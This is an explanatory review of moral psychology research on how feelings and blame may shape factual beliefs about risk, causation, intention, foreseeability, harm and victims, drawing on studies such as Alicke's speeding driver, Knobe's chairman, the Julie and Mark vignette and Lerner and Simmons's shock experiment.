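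However, the photographs changed people's feelings only slightly, lowering their ratings of how pleasant the risk made them feel from 18.5 to 17.4 on a 100-point scale. The experiment was also about risk alone, not the relation between risk and benefit. Efendić's data suggest that recalling deaths worked partly by making people feel worse, so memory and feeling may be two steps in one process.

*On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* points out that most research assumes feelings drive perceptions of risk and not the reverse. But the affect heuristic can explain the second study only if influence runs in both directions. The text describing the risk of nuclear power as low must first change a factual belief, the new belief must improve the reader's feeling about nuclear power, and that feeling must then raise her estimate of the benefits.

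### Do careful thinkers keep the two apart?

If the negative relation comes from quick reliance on feelings, people who are good at resisting their first thoughts should show less of it. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with 41 university students, who rated the 64 activities and took several tests of mental ability. One test had three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Students who solved more of them tended to have a weaker negative relation between their risk and benefit ratings (a correlation of 0.44, or 0.32 after allowing for general intelligence). Working memory made no clear difference. Skagerlund and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small, and a correlation of this size in 41 people could easily disappear in a larger study.

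A much larger survey found nearly the opposite. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) reported answers from 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccines, stem cells and genetically engineered crops. Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected the negative relation between perceived risks and benefits to be weaker among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking than among people who said they did not. Instead, people who enjoyed hard thinking judged riskier things to have fewer benefits, while the others judged them to have more.

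The two studies measured different things, enjoyment of hard problems and skill at solving them. Some people who dislike thinking may also have given similar numbers for everything on a long questionnaire, as Carla would, which produces a positive correlation. Beyond careless answers, people who enjoy thinking may have built more one-sided cases for or against vaccines and engineered crops, much as the Cultural Cognition Project suspects that people who are good at handling evidence do.

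### Disliking something and condemning it

Having a good or bad feeling about something is different from judging it morally. A person can hate the idea of skydiving without thinking that skydivers do anything wrong, and a gambler can love casinos and believe that gambling is immoral. People also apply their moral judgments to others in a way that they don't apply their likes and dislikes. Still, condemning an act usually involves having a bad feeling about it. The affect heuristic could therefore lead someone who believes that executions are wrong to believe that they do not deter murder, even if that person has no wish to believe the second claim and no argument for it.

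Finucane et al. and Efendic et al. tested only part of that route in their experiments on technologies. They gave people facts about safety or usefulness, not arguments about right and wrong, and found that changing one factual belief can change another, possibly through a feeling.

The students' ratings in Skagerlund and colleagues' study suggest that condemnation may matter as well. On the 7-point scale, they rated shoplifting (5.38) and cheating on a partner (5.17) about as risky as mountaineering (5.07) and skydiving (4.93), but only roughly half as beneficial (1.51 and 1.58, compared with 3.17 and 3.08). Shoplifting obviously benefits the thief, who gets the goods for free. Perhaps the students could not see this benefit because they disapproved. Or perhaps they subtracted the shopkeeper's loss, in which case they answered a slightly different question and made no factual mistake.

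## Does blame change what people think someone caused, intended or foresaw?

Blame normally depends on facts. Before blaming a driver for a crash, people should know whether he caused it, meant to cause it or could have foreseen it. But experiments suggest that moral judgments can also change beliefs about these facts, so that the worse people think of the driver, the more they regard him as the cause.

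It is hard to know what people's answers mean, because "You caused this" is often an accusation. Someone who says a driver caused a crash may have changed her mind about how it happened, or she may only mean that it was the driver's fault. Only the first would be a case of blame changing a factual belief.

### The speeding driver

In *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 psychology students read about John, who was driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car at an intersection. Half read that he was rushing home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was rushing home to hide a vial of cocaine. Each story also included another possible cause: oil on the road, a branch covering a stop sign, or a second driver who ignored one. The students then completed the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". Of the 87 who read about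 the cocaine, 69 named John, compared with 43 of the 87 who read about the present.

The motive made less difference when students rated John as a cause on a scale. His average rating was 5.70 out of 10 with the present and 6.50 with the cocaine. A question that allows only one answer can make a small shift look large, because a student who is almost evenly divided between John and the oil needs only a slight change of view to name John.

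Part of the shift may also come from ordinary inference. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes replications in which the philosopher Justin Sytsma found that people think the man with the cocaine is a worse driver. If people are right, his driving probably contributed more to the crash.

Another of Alicke's studies has a similar weakness. In one of its stories, a company president sees a letter in Jack's desk that accuses Jack's rival Henry of alcoholism, and Henry loses his job and eventually his marriage. Students rated Jack as more of a cause of Henry's losses when he had written the letter than when someone else had sent it to him and made him angry. But if Jack wrote the letter, it wouldn't have existed without him, so he did contribute more.

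Alicke's last study suggests that facts affect judgments of cause far more than blame does. A businessman named Starn poisons his partner's dinner, either on purpose, to take over their company, or by mistake after drinking too much. The 382 students rated the poisoning and three other possible causes of death from 0 to 10, and Alicke subtracted the average of the other three from the rating of the poisoning. The result was 2.75 when Starn meant to kill and 1.94 when he did not. It was 4.98 when the partner would have lived without the poison, and −0.95 when the partner was about to die of liver disease anyway. People who condemned Starn still took the coroner's findings into account, just as the extraverts in Kunda's review did not decide that they were introverts. Students also rated the partner's own illness as more of a cause if it was alcoholism than if it was diabetes, so blame can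 attach to victims too.

### Rival explanations

In 1992 Alicke offered two possible explanations and didn't choose between them. People may want to put a "stain" on a wrongdoer and exaggerate his causal role to justify it. Or they may expect bad behaviour to be more harmful than good behaviour and apply that expectation too widely, which requires no motive. Alicke's later work develops the first explanation into what Güver and Kneer call the bias view, which holds that people want to blame someone and then find the causation, or the guilty mind, that blame requires.

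Other researchers think broken rules affect judgments of cause by bringing alternatives to mind. Suppose a cat startles Lauren on a footpath, she steps aside, and Mark, rollerblading behind her, runs into her. Most people say the cat caused the accident, but if a rule bans rollerblading there, most say Mark did. On this view, the ban leads people to imagine Mark staying off the path, and they see that there would then have been no collision. They have noticed something true, so the effect is not a bias. *Causal superseding* describes recent work that traces such effects to how far an action departs from what is morally or statistically normal. It argues that one person's wrongdoing also affects how much other people seem to have caused the outcome. Consistent with this, Alicke's students rated John much lower as a cause when the other driver had run a stop sign, although the bias view can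 explain that too.

Gilbert, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that when a character named Julia had relevant knowledge, people thought of ways to prevent the outcome that were more within her control, and this predicted higher ratings of her as a cause. The same process may explain another of Alicke's results, in which a man misses a concert after four delays of equal length. Students who were asked how things could have gone differently mentioned a police stop more often if he had been speeding, which was within his control, than if the police had mistaken his car for a stolen one.

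Another possibility is that people take "caused" to mean "is responsible for". Some researchers think this happens only in certain contexts. Sytsma thinks that responsibility is part of the ordinary meaning of "cause", and that people use the word correctly when they apply it more readily to someone who is properly responsible for the harm. The accounts make different predictions about cases where someone breaks a rule unrelated to the accident.

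| Account | Breaking a relevant rule | Breaking an irrelevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| The wish to blame distorts judgment | More of a cause | More of a cause |
| Broken rules bring alternatives to mind | More of a cause | No difference |
| "Cause" includes proper responsibility | More of a cause | No difference |
| People sometimes hear "caused" as "is to blame for" | More of a cause | More of a cause, if people blame him |

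### Green caps and sailor's knots

Güver and Kneer tested these predictions in five experiments with 2,688 Americans. In one story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd without knowing it can burn. His cigarette ignites it and the fire injures several people. In some versions Mark breaks a festival rule by smoking when it is banned, going topless when that is banned, or deciding not to wear the green cap everyone was asked to wear for a world record attempt.

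In another story, sparks from a construction site set fire to rubbish bags that Mark left outside his building. Depending on the version, the rules forbid leaving things near the entrance, require blue bags when his are grey, or require tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot.

The table shows how much each broken rule increased agreement that Mark caused the injuries, in standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 large). Some people read a single version, while others saw the version without a broken rule beside a version with one.

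| Rule broken | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Bags, one version | Bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

People thought Mark was more of a cause of the accident when he wasn't wearing the required green cap, even though wearing it would not have put out his cigarette. This counts against Sytsma's account and against the appeal to alternatives. The appeal to alternatives could still explain the result if people thought that obeying the rule would have made the accident less likely, but Güver and Kneer did not ask about this. When people saw two versions together, most gave the same rating to the man who broke an irrelevant rule and the man who broke none. Apparently they did not think the rule mattered, although some may have repeated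 their answer because they could see what the experiment was about.

Güver and Kneer conclude that the wish to blame distorts causal judgment. Another possible explanation is that someone annoyed with Mark for spoiling the record agrees that he "caused the injuries", meaning that he deserves some blame, and withdraws the accusation when she sees an otherwise identical man beside him. Güver and Kneer accept that this explanation fits most of their results. But they object that, in the festival scenario, about two thirds of people rated the two men differently when one had broken the smoking ban, and that it would be odd for people to read one question in two senses on the same page.

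Their statistical analysis doesn't settle whether blame biases causal judgments. The effect of the rules on causal ratings disappeared once they controlled for blame ratings, as the bias view predicts. But the same result could occur if people took "caused" to mean "is to blame for", because they would then answer the two questions in nearly the same way.

### Was the patient already dead?

Calling a patient dead is less likely to sound like an accusation than saying a surgeon caused his death. Nair-Collins and Gerend (2015), in *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation*, told 219 Americans about John, who is permanently unconscious after a car accident and cannot breathe without a machine. In one version, he has signed a donor card, his family agrees, and a surgeon removes his organs and saves other patients. In the other, he has refused to donate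 on religious grounds, and the surgeon takes his organs at night out of hatred for his race and religion. A second experiment gave 267 people a similar pair of stories about a homeless man and a surgeon who either has a guardian's permission or wants a bonus to buy a boat.

| Percentage who said yes | First study, good version | First study, bad version | Second study, good version | Second study, bad version |
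|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient was already dead | 69 | 34 | 54 | 35 |
| The surgeon caused his death | 20 | 62 | 33 | 66 |

These differences are large, given that the patient's body is in the same state in both versions. Nair-Collins and Gerend explain them mainly by motivated reasoning, in which people who approve of the operation don't want it to be a killing and so conclude that the patient had already died.

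However, there is a less interesting explanation. Hospitals follow a "dead donor rule", which forbids removing vital organs if this would kill the donor. Readers who know roughly how transplants work could infer that a hospital with everyone's permission had determined that John was dead, but they couldn't infer this about a surgeon who ignores every other rule.

Scholars also disagree about whether brain death, which John's condition resembles, is really death. Two readers could therefore agree about the state of his brain, heart and lungs and disagree only about whether to call him dead. Nair-Collins and Gerend consider the possibility that death is partly a moral concept. If it is, people may be applying it properly when they consider the morality of the operation.

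### The chairman who did not care

The best-known experiment on intention comes from Joshua Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of the people who read this story, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help", only 23 percent said the chairman helped it intentionally. Many Labs 2 (2018), in which teams around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the same effect with thousands of participants.

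On the bias view, people want to blame the chairman, and they see an intention because blame seems to require one. Knobe himself thinks moral considerations are part of how people understand intentional action. Under either explanation, people can be right about what was in the chairman's mind, since the story states what he knew, wanted and did not care about.

People may also use "intentionally" to mark a real difference between the two cases. A man who goes ahead despite a known harm shows that he will accept it for the sake of profit, which he doesn't have to do when the known effect is a benefit.

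Blame seems to affect people's answers less when they are asked directly what someone knew or wanted. Güver and Kneer asked such questions about the festival and the rubbish bags. Among people who read a single version, breaking a silly rule led them to blame Mark more but made no clear difference to whether they thought he knew about or wanted the injuries.

### Could the wrongdoer have done otherwise?

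Wrongdoing may also affect beliefs about free will. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, discuss an experiment about a computer that predicts everything that will happen with perfect accuracy. Most people said that a man who robbed a bank, as the computer had predicted, could still have chosen not to, but most did not say this about a man who went jogging or saved a child. Clark and colleagues think that people want to hold wrongdoers responsible and believe that responsibility requires free will.

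In one of their own experiments, they weakened this motive by having participants read that moral responsibility can survive without free will. These participants became less inclined to say that free will is compatible with a universe in which earlier events determine everything. This supports the motivational account, but participants were judging whether two ideas are compatible, not what the universe is like.

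Earlier work by Clark and others (2014) made the bolder claim that thinking about wrongdoing strengthens people's belief that humans in general have free will. That effect would be harder to dismiss as a way of criticizing one offender. It would also be hard to explain as a response to evidence, since a stranger's crime is little evidence about free will in general. However, Monroe and Ysidron's *Not So Motivated After All?* (2021) reports three replication attempts that found no consistent effect on general belief. People attributed more free will to wrongdoers, but also to people who did unusually good or merely strange things. Clark and others replied with new studies and meta-analyses that they take to support the original claim, so the general effect remains in dispute.

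### The child in the bath

Studies of foreseeability vary the outcome of an action. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) uses a story in which Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath while she answers the phone. She comes back after five minutes and finds him drowned. Beth does the same, but finds her son where she left him. In one experiment, 566 people each read about one of the mothers.

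Participants gave the two mothers similar ratings for what each knew and believed about the danger. But they put the probability of an accident at 59 percent for Anna and 47 percent for Beth, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have thought an accident was likely. They also judged Anna's action more wrong and more deserving of punishment.

Estimating a risk as a percentage doesn't accuse anyone, so the drowning probably changed what people believed about the risk. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) uses the term "backwards inference" for reasoning from an outcome to what was in someone's mind.

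Kneer and Machery's analysis suggests that the outcome makes the accident seem more probable, so people see the mother as more negligent and therefore judge her more harshly. Kneer and Skoczen (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found the same pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, also traced the effect of outcomes on blame mainly to perceived negligence, using stories about a man who kills a suspected intruder. If this order is right, the factual belief comes before the blame, as in the usual picture of moral reasoning. But Kneer and Machery's participants answered the moral question first, so blame could have affected their probability estimates too.

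The change in belief may also be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of such an accident is either 30 or 70 percent, with both equally likely, so her estimate is 50 percent. The outcome is evidence about which figure is right. By the rules of probability, she should raise her estimate to 58 percent after a drowning and lower it to 42 percent after a safe return. That 16-point gap is larger than the one in the experiment. Kneer and Machery reply that negligence depends on the risk when the mother left the room, before anyone knew the outcome. This explains why people should not blame Anna more after a drowning, but it does not show that their estimates of the risk were irrational.

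In another experiment, 95 people read about both mothers. 87 percent blamed them equally, but only 64 percent gave them equal punishment. Güver and Kneer report that the effect of outcomes on perceived negligence also disappears when people see both cases, and they take this as a sign of bias. But a perfectly rational reader would also treat the mothers alike, because the two stories together show that leaving a child by a bath sometimes ends in death and sometimes does not, and this evidence applies equally to both mothers.

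The last two of Güver and Kneer's experiments come closest to testing whether blame itself changes foreseeability. They used the rubbish bag story and a new one in which Mark's bullet hits a hiker who has fallen down a hill beside a shooting range. Some people judged whether Mark could reasonably have foreseen injuries without yet knowing about the accident, and irrelevant rules made no clear difference to their answers. People who already knew about it found the injuries more foreseeable if Mark had used the wrong knot or brought potato chips to the range.

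Güver and Kneer attribute this to hindsight bias, but hindsight alone cannot explain why a knot would matter, because people who read that Mark broke no rule also knew about the accident. Blame could explain it, though the effects were modest (0.28 to 0.53 standard deviations) and neither experiment established that the rules mattered more after the accident than before it.

Judgments of foreseeability therefore show a change in factual belief most clearly, but there is much better evidence that outcomes cause this change than that blame does. The effects on judgments of causation and intention are larger and more directly tied to blame, but people could have given the same answers without disagreeing about what happened. A better test would provoke blame with a silly rule, as Güver and Kneer did, and then ask for the probability of the accident as a percentage. They used the phrase "could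 have reasonably foreseen", which can itself be a way of finding fault.

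## Do people see harm in harmless acts because they find them wrong?

The stories about blame mostly involve a real injury or loss, so people can disagree only about who caused it. Psychologists have also written stories in which people break a taboo and nobody suffers. If readers condemn such an act and still say it does harm, their belief in the harm cannot come from the story. It may come from their condemnation, but they may also be drawing on what they know about similar acts.

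Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) used several stories of this kind. In one, a woman cuts up her country's old flag and cleans the bathroom with the rags. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that relatively liberal students at the University of Pennsylvania, and other well-off people in Philadelphia, did not think such acts wrong if they saw no harm to others. Poorer people, especially in Brazil, did think them wrong. Haidt attributed this to a broader morality that included respect for authority and tradition. On that interpretation, people can condemn an act without believing it hurts anyone.

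### Julie and Mark

The best-known story comes from an unpublished study by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000). Julie and Mark are brother and sister, travelling in France during a college holiday. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer.

Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that people could not object to it as harmful. They interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia, and the interviewer argued with those who condemned the siblings. Many students mentioned inbreeding, then remembered the contraception. Others said the siblings would suffer emotionally, and the interviewer replied that no harm had been done. Eventually many said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding",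 which means stubbornly keeping a moral judgment while puzzled and unable to support it with reasons.

The share of the 31 students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent at the end, a change of about four people. Stanley (2019) notes that researchers have found similar effects with stories about homosexuality, unusual forms of masturbation and eating a pet dog.

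Haidt thinks that people feel a flash of revulsion, immediately judge the act wrong, and only then search for reasons. On this view, the harms they name are rationalizations. But if the students gave up these claims as soon as someone challenged them, they may never have believed what they said. In that case, their moral judgment changed what they said about the siblings' future without changing any factual belief.

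### Does the mind supply a victim?

Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that people really see harm in harmless acts they find wrong, and see it immediately. Hester, Payne and Gray argue in *Promiscuous condemnation* that people recognize wrongdoing by comparing it with a template, in which one person intentionally damages another, who suffers. When an act fits part of the template, people fill in the rest, so someone who sees a deliberate breach of a norm tends to see a victim too. Gray calls this "dyadic completion", because the template has two people in it.

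Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested the idea with acts that seem to have no victim, such as sexually defiling a corpse or watching animals mate in order to become aroused. People saw victims and suffering in such acts, especially when they had to answer quickly. This counts against Haidt's explanation, because making up an excuse takes time, so people in a hurry should see fewer victims.

However, a person in a hurry also has less time to ask whether a familiar danger applies to the case. Someone who believes that sex between siblings usually ends badly may need a moment to register that this time it did not. The effect of time pressure is therefore evidence against the idea that people find victims by slowly searching for ways to justify their judgment, but it does not show that judging an act wrong makes people see a victim.

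Hester and colleagues avoided the problem of background knowledge by using meaningless verbs. They showed 54 Americans 76 sentences each, half like "John pelled" and half like "John pelled Mary", and gave them five seconds to call each act immoral or not immoral. People called the act immoral 24 percent of the time when John was alone and 52 percent when there was someone he might have hurt. In later experiments, people condemned acts described with meaningless verbs more often under time pressure.

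People guessing between two answers would choose "immoral" about half the time, so the 52 percent is weak evidence on its own. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of sentence. But this experiment shows that a possible victim makes an act seem wrong, which is the usual direction of influence. An experimenter could test the reverse by telling people that pelling is immoral and then asking whether it hurts anyone.

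Some people also seem to condemn acts without seeing a victim. When Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 students, seven of them (27 percent) called the woman's behaviour morally wrong. Those seven wrote about respect for the nation's history and symbols, not about anyone suffering. But seven people is a small number, and Gray could answer that they had time to replace a first impression of harm with a more presentable reason.

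### Did anyone believe the story?

The main reply to Haidt is that his students had good reasons all along. They did not believe the story was harmless, but the interview made it hard for them to say so.

In their first study, Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students how believable they found four parts of the story, without asking whether the siblings had done wrong.

| Part of the story | Average believability (0 to 100) |
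|---|---|
| They will keep it secret | 83 |
| They will not do it again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or people close to them | 20 |

Every student found at least one of the four hard to believe, rating it 40 or less. People have trouble setting aside what they think they know, as with the "even if" questions in Liu and Ditto's survey. In an experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), people read cases that linked risk-taking to success or failure as a firefighter. After learning that the evidence was worthless, they still judged as though the link were real.

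The second study imitated Haidt's interviews. Of 28 students, 21 said what Julie and Mark did was not OK. They could choose reasons from a list of five harms, add their own, or choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then reminded 19 of them of the siblings' precautions and said it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict. The average number of harms students chose from the list dropped from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose the "just feel it's wrong" statement at some point.

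By Haidt's standards these students were dumbfounded. But when asked, all 21 told the interviewer they could not believe that the sex would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had withdrawn their harm-based reasons while still expecting harm. When the interviewer pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Most said they had felt pressure to drop those reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

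The students had even withdrawn reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address. Two of the listed harms were things that could have happened, and an act can be risky even if no harm results. People can still condemn a drunk driver who got home safely, for example. Ten students had also appealed to a moral rule, which does not depend on harm, yet seven of them later said they had no strong reason.

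The third study set out to count the people who really were dumbfounded. Fifty-three students judged the siblings in one survey, and four weeks later said whether they believed the story was harmless. They also said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it hurts nobody. Only 14 both believed that the siblings came to no harm and thought that harmless breaches of a norm are acceptable. Four of these 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings, and Royzman and colleagues interviewed them:

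- One said he had only been reporting what society thinks.
- One withdrew her condemnation.
- One decided that harmless acts can be wrong after all.
- One admitted the contradiction and kept his verdict anyway.

Royzman and colleagues conclude that the rate of dumbfounding is 1 in 53, or about 2 percent. The 53 include people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, which lowers the rate. Among the 36 who originally condemned the siblings, the rate is about 3 percent, still far below Haidt's 68 percent.

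These results are a serious problem for dumbfounding, but much less of one for reverse influence. A student might condemn the siblings first and, as a result, expect them to have a miserable future. Royzman and colleagues would count her as having a reason, and so exclude her as a possible case of dumbfounding. They accept that many of their students may have inferred from the wrongness of the act that the siblings would "pay the price". They add that such beliefs would still be sincere, which is a good answer to Haidt but does not rule out reverse influence.

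Their statistics also cannot show whether people saw harm first or condemned the siblings first. Condemnation had a correlation of 0.60 with doubt that the siblings' relationship would survive intact, and only 0.30 with disgust. When Royzman and colleagues considered both together, only doubt still predicted condemnation. This suggests that disgust matters less than Haidt thought. But they measured doubt four weeks after people judged the siblings, and disgust six weeks after, so the judgment may have caused the doubt. Following people's views of harm and wrongness over time would be a better test.

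### Other reasons that people struggle to state

Later work suggests that dumbfounding depends partly on what people have to justify. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people struggled more often to justify their judgment of a harmless but offensive act than of a harmful one. They struggled much less often when they had to justify their judgment of the person who did it. Some people who condemn Julie and Mark may therefore be judging their character. In earlier studies by Royzman and others, people called the siblings impulsive and irresponsible, and someone can be both without causing harm.

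*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, describes another experiment, which Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008. They gave some people a distracting second task. These people became dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts were the same and they were no easier to persuade. Haidt would expect this if verdicts do not depend on reasoning. But a distracted person may also have a good reason and fail to put it into words.

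Another objection, which Sousa, Piazza and colleagues argue for, is that people judge a harmful act wrong when they think it unjust, not simply because it causes harm. Most people see nothing immoral in boxers hurting each other or in someone ending a relationship. Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, gave 888 Americans one of two versions of such a story. In the unjust versions, for example, a boxer lands an illegal punch, or a woman leaves a considerate boyfriend without explanation. Across all the stories, 97 percent of people agreed that the main character could foresee the harm, but many more people condemned the character in the unjust versions than in the other versions.

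This shows that harm alone is not enough for condemnation. It is weaker evidence that a separate perception of injustice leads people to condemn, because "unjust" and "morally wrong" mean nearly the same thing to many people. The answers to the two questions correlated at between 0.82 and 0.89. Kürthy and Sousa also studied only acts that do hurt someone. Julie and Mark do not obviously treat anyone unjustly, unless readers suspect that one of them took advantage of the other. Such readers would also be adding a fact to the story, but one about exploitation rather than suffering.

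### Showing that no one was hurt

Suppose an aunt learns about Julie and Mark and is appalled. A cousin tries to change her mind by showing that they are happy ten years later. Whether this works depends on why she believes there was harm. She may have invented the harm after reaching her verdict, as Haidt thinks. She may have seen the harm and the wrong together, each reinforcing the other, as Gray thinks. Or she may have been reporting a risk she believes such relationships carry, as Royzman and colleagues think.

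In the network of beliefs described earlier, let W be her belief that the act was wrong and H her belief that it does harm. In the invented example below, both start at 0.6 under all three accounts. The cousin then removes h, which is all the support for H that does not come from her verdict.

| Where the belief in harm came from | Equations | h before and after | W after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
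| Invented after the verdict | W = 0.6; H = h + ½W | 0.3, then 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Perceived together with the wrong | W = 0.3 + ½H; H = h + ½W | 0.3, then 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Real background risk | W = 0.3 + ½H; H = h | 0.6, then 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the aunt invented the harm, the cousin's evidence will not change her verdict. She may stop talking about Julie's feelings, but she will bring up the grandparents instead, or say that the act is just wrong. To change her mind, he would have to change how she feels about it.

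If she perceives the harm and the wrong together, his evidence will somewhat weaken her judgment that the act is wrong, because her belief in harm was supporting it. But as long as the act still seems wrong to her, she will keep seeing some harm in it, and may find a new victim when he rules out the old one.

If she is reporting a real risk, her supporting belief is about siblings in general. One happy pair is hardly evidence against it, just as one drunk driver getting home safely is hardly evidence that drunk driving is safe. To bring h down to zero, the cousin would need evidence about many such pairs. If he had it, her verdict would weaken more than under either of the other accounts. An observer who saw that the news about Julie and Mark didn't change her mind might wrongly conclude that no facts could.

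She may also think that breaking the norm is wrong whatever happens, as 42 percent of the students in the third study did. Proof that the act was harmless then seems irrelevant. But when Royzman and colleagues asked these students why, 71 percent gave reasons that appealed to bad consequences in general. For many of them, the apparent judgment that the act is inherently wrong may rest on a factual belief about what would happen if people stopped observing the norm, and the story of two discreet siblings provides no evidence about that.

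## Why are innocent victims sometimes thought to deserve their fate?

Some of the students who condemned Julie and Mark may have expected them to "pay the price" because they had done wrong. People also seem to reason in the opposite direction. When they see someone suffer, they may conclude that the person did something to cause it or is not a very good person. Psychologists call it victim derogation when people think less of an innocent person because that person has suffered.

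The psychologist Melvin Lerner proposed that people derogate victims because they need to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. Lerner and Simmons (1966) wrote in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* that people who thought their efforts had no bearing on what happened to them would be "virtually incapacitated". A student who studies for an exam assumes that the work will pay off. To rely on this link between effort and outcome, people have to believe that it holds for everyone. An innocent stranger's suffering is a counterexample, so it threatens the observer's confidence in her own plans.

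In the cases from earlier sections, someone began by condemning an act, such as an execution or a speeding driver's errand. Lerner's observer need not condemn anything. She starts from a general conviction that the world is just, and changes her view of the victim to fit it. This conviction is partly a factual belief, because it concerns how the world is as well as how it ought to be. Someone who thinks the world should be just but often isn't can accept that an innocent person is suffering without revising any belief.

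### Ways to keep the belief

Suppose a drunk driver hits a university student and leaves her paralysed. The table lists some ways an observer could keep believing that the world is just.

| Response | Example | Factual belief that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Helping her | Raising money for her care | None |
| Blaming her conduct | "She wasn't looking" | What caused the accident |
| Lowering her character | "She was always selfish" | What she is like |
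| Expecting later compensation | "This will make her stronger" | What will happen to her |
| Playing down her suffering | "She is coping well" | How much she suffers |
| Distancing oneself | "She is nothing like me" | How similar the two people are |

Helping makes the world a little more just, so the observer doesn't have to misjudge anything. The other responses change what the observer believes without helping the student. Any of those beliefs could be true, and they show bias only if the observer adopts them because they make the accident easier to accept.

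Lerner and Simmons expected people to look for fault in a victim's conduct before they look for fault in her character. People can change what they do more easily than what they are, so a world that rewards good conduct is easier to control. In an earlier experiment by Lerner, chance determined which of two workers received a reward. Observers thought the rewarded worker had performed better, but did not find that worker more attractive. According to Lerner (1980), observers who can find no fault in a victim's conduct may decide that he is the kind of person who is likely to harm others, which is a factual prediction.

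Statements that blame someone's conduct don't always sound like blame. In *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (2019), people attributed harm to causes the victim could have controlled, and they believed that others would not take such statements as blame. These attributions are therefore better evidence of a changed causal belief than "Mark caused the injuries", which can easily be an accusation.

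### The student who received shocks

Lerner and Simmons recruited 75 women from an introductory psychology course and analysed the answers of 72. In small groups, the women met another student, who was secretly working for the experimenters. Their task was to study her for signs of emotion as she learned pairs of nonsense syllables. On a monitor, they then saw her pretend to receive electric shocks for her mistakes and cry out in pain for ten minutes. The footage was recorded but looked live.

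The researchers tried to make the victim hard to blame. She had only signed up for an experiment, and anyone would make mistakes on this task. Only some observers could end her suffering. One group voted on what would happen in a second session and learned that she would earn money instead of receiving shocks. Another voted but did not learn the result. In the "martyr" group, she refused to take part until the experimenter told her that the observers would otherwise lose their course credit.

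Observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable to unlikable, for a total between 15 and 135. Lerner and Simmons subtracted each observer's earlier rating of herself from this total.

| What observers believed | Observers | Average rating, compared with self |
|---|---|---|
| Their vote had won her a paid session | 14 | −5.07 |
| The shocks were in the past, and she was fine | 10 | −11.10 |
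| The experiment was over | 14 | −12.85 |
| They had voted but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 |
| She would receive more shocks | 14 | −25.78 |
| She had accepted the shocks for their sake | 9 | −34.00 |

Observers who expected the victim to receive more shocks rated her about 21 points lower than observers who had rescued her. Nearly everyone who could vote chose to reward her, so the observers were not indifferent to her suffering. But voting changed their opinion of her only if they knew it had worked.

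The evidence is weaker for the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people think less of a victim when they expect her suffering to continue. Observers who expected more shocks differed by 13 points from those who thought the experiment was over, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Lerner and Simmons also read the observers' written comments on the experiment, of which 40 were mainly positive and 25 mainly negative. The women who criticized the experiment rated the victim at −5.16 on average, compared with −24.35 for those who praised it. Lerner and Simmons concluded that an observer has to choose between thinking that something unjust is happening and thinking less of the victim. If so, condemning an act can protect a person from this bias. But the observers' opinions of the victim may have come first. An observer who thought from the start that the victim was making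 a fuss would have had a low opinion of her and little reason to object to the shocks.

### What the observers could have inferred

Perhaps the observers learned something real about the victim. A person who sits through painful shocks instead of leaving may seem timid, and one who first refuses and then gives in may seem easily pushed around. Three psychologists who watched a rehearsal thought the martyr was acting generously, but the students may have disagreed, which could explain why they gave her the lowest ratings of all.

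This explanation is less convincing for the 21-point difference, because both groups had watched the same recording. The victim's reward also came from the observers' votes, so it was not evidence of her character. Still, observers who expected more shocks may have imagined her meekly returning for them.

Guilt is another possibility. The martyr suffered so that the observers could have their course credit, and people sometimes think less of those they have harmed. Cialdini, Kenrick and Hoerig raised this alternative in 1976, asking in the title of their article whether derogation was "just world or just justification". But guilt does not easily explain the low ratings from observers who had voted to help and were waiting for the result.

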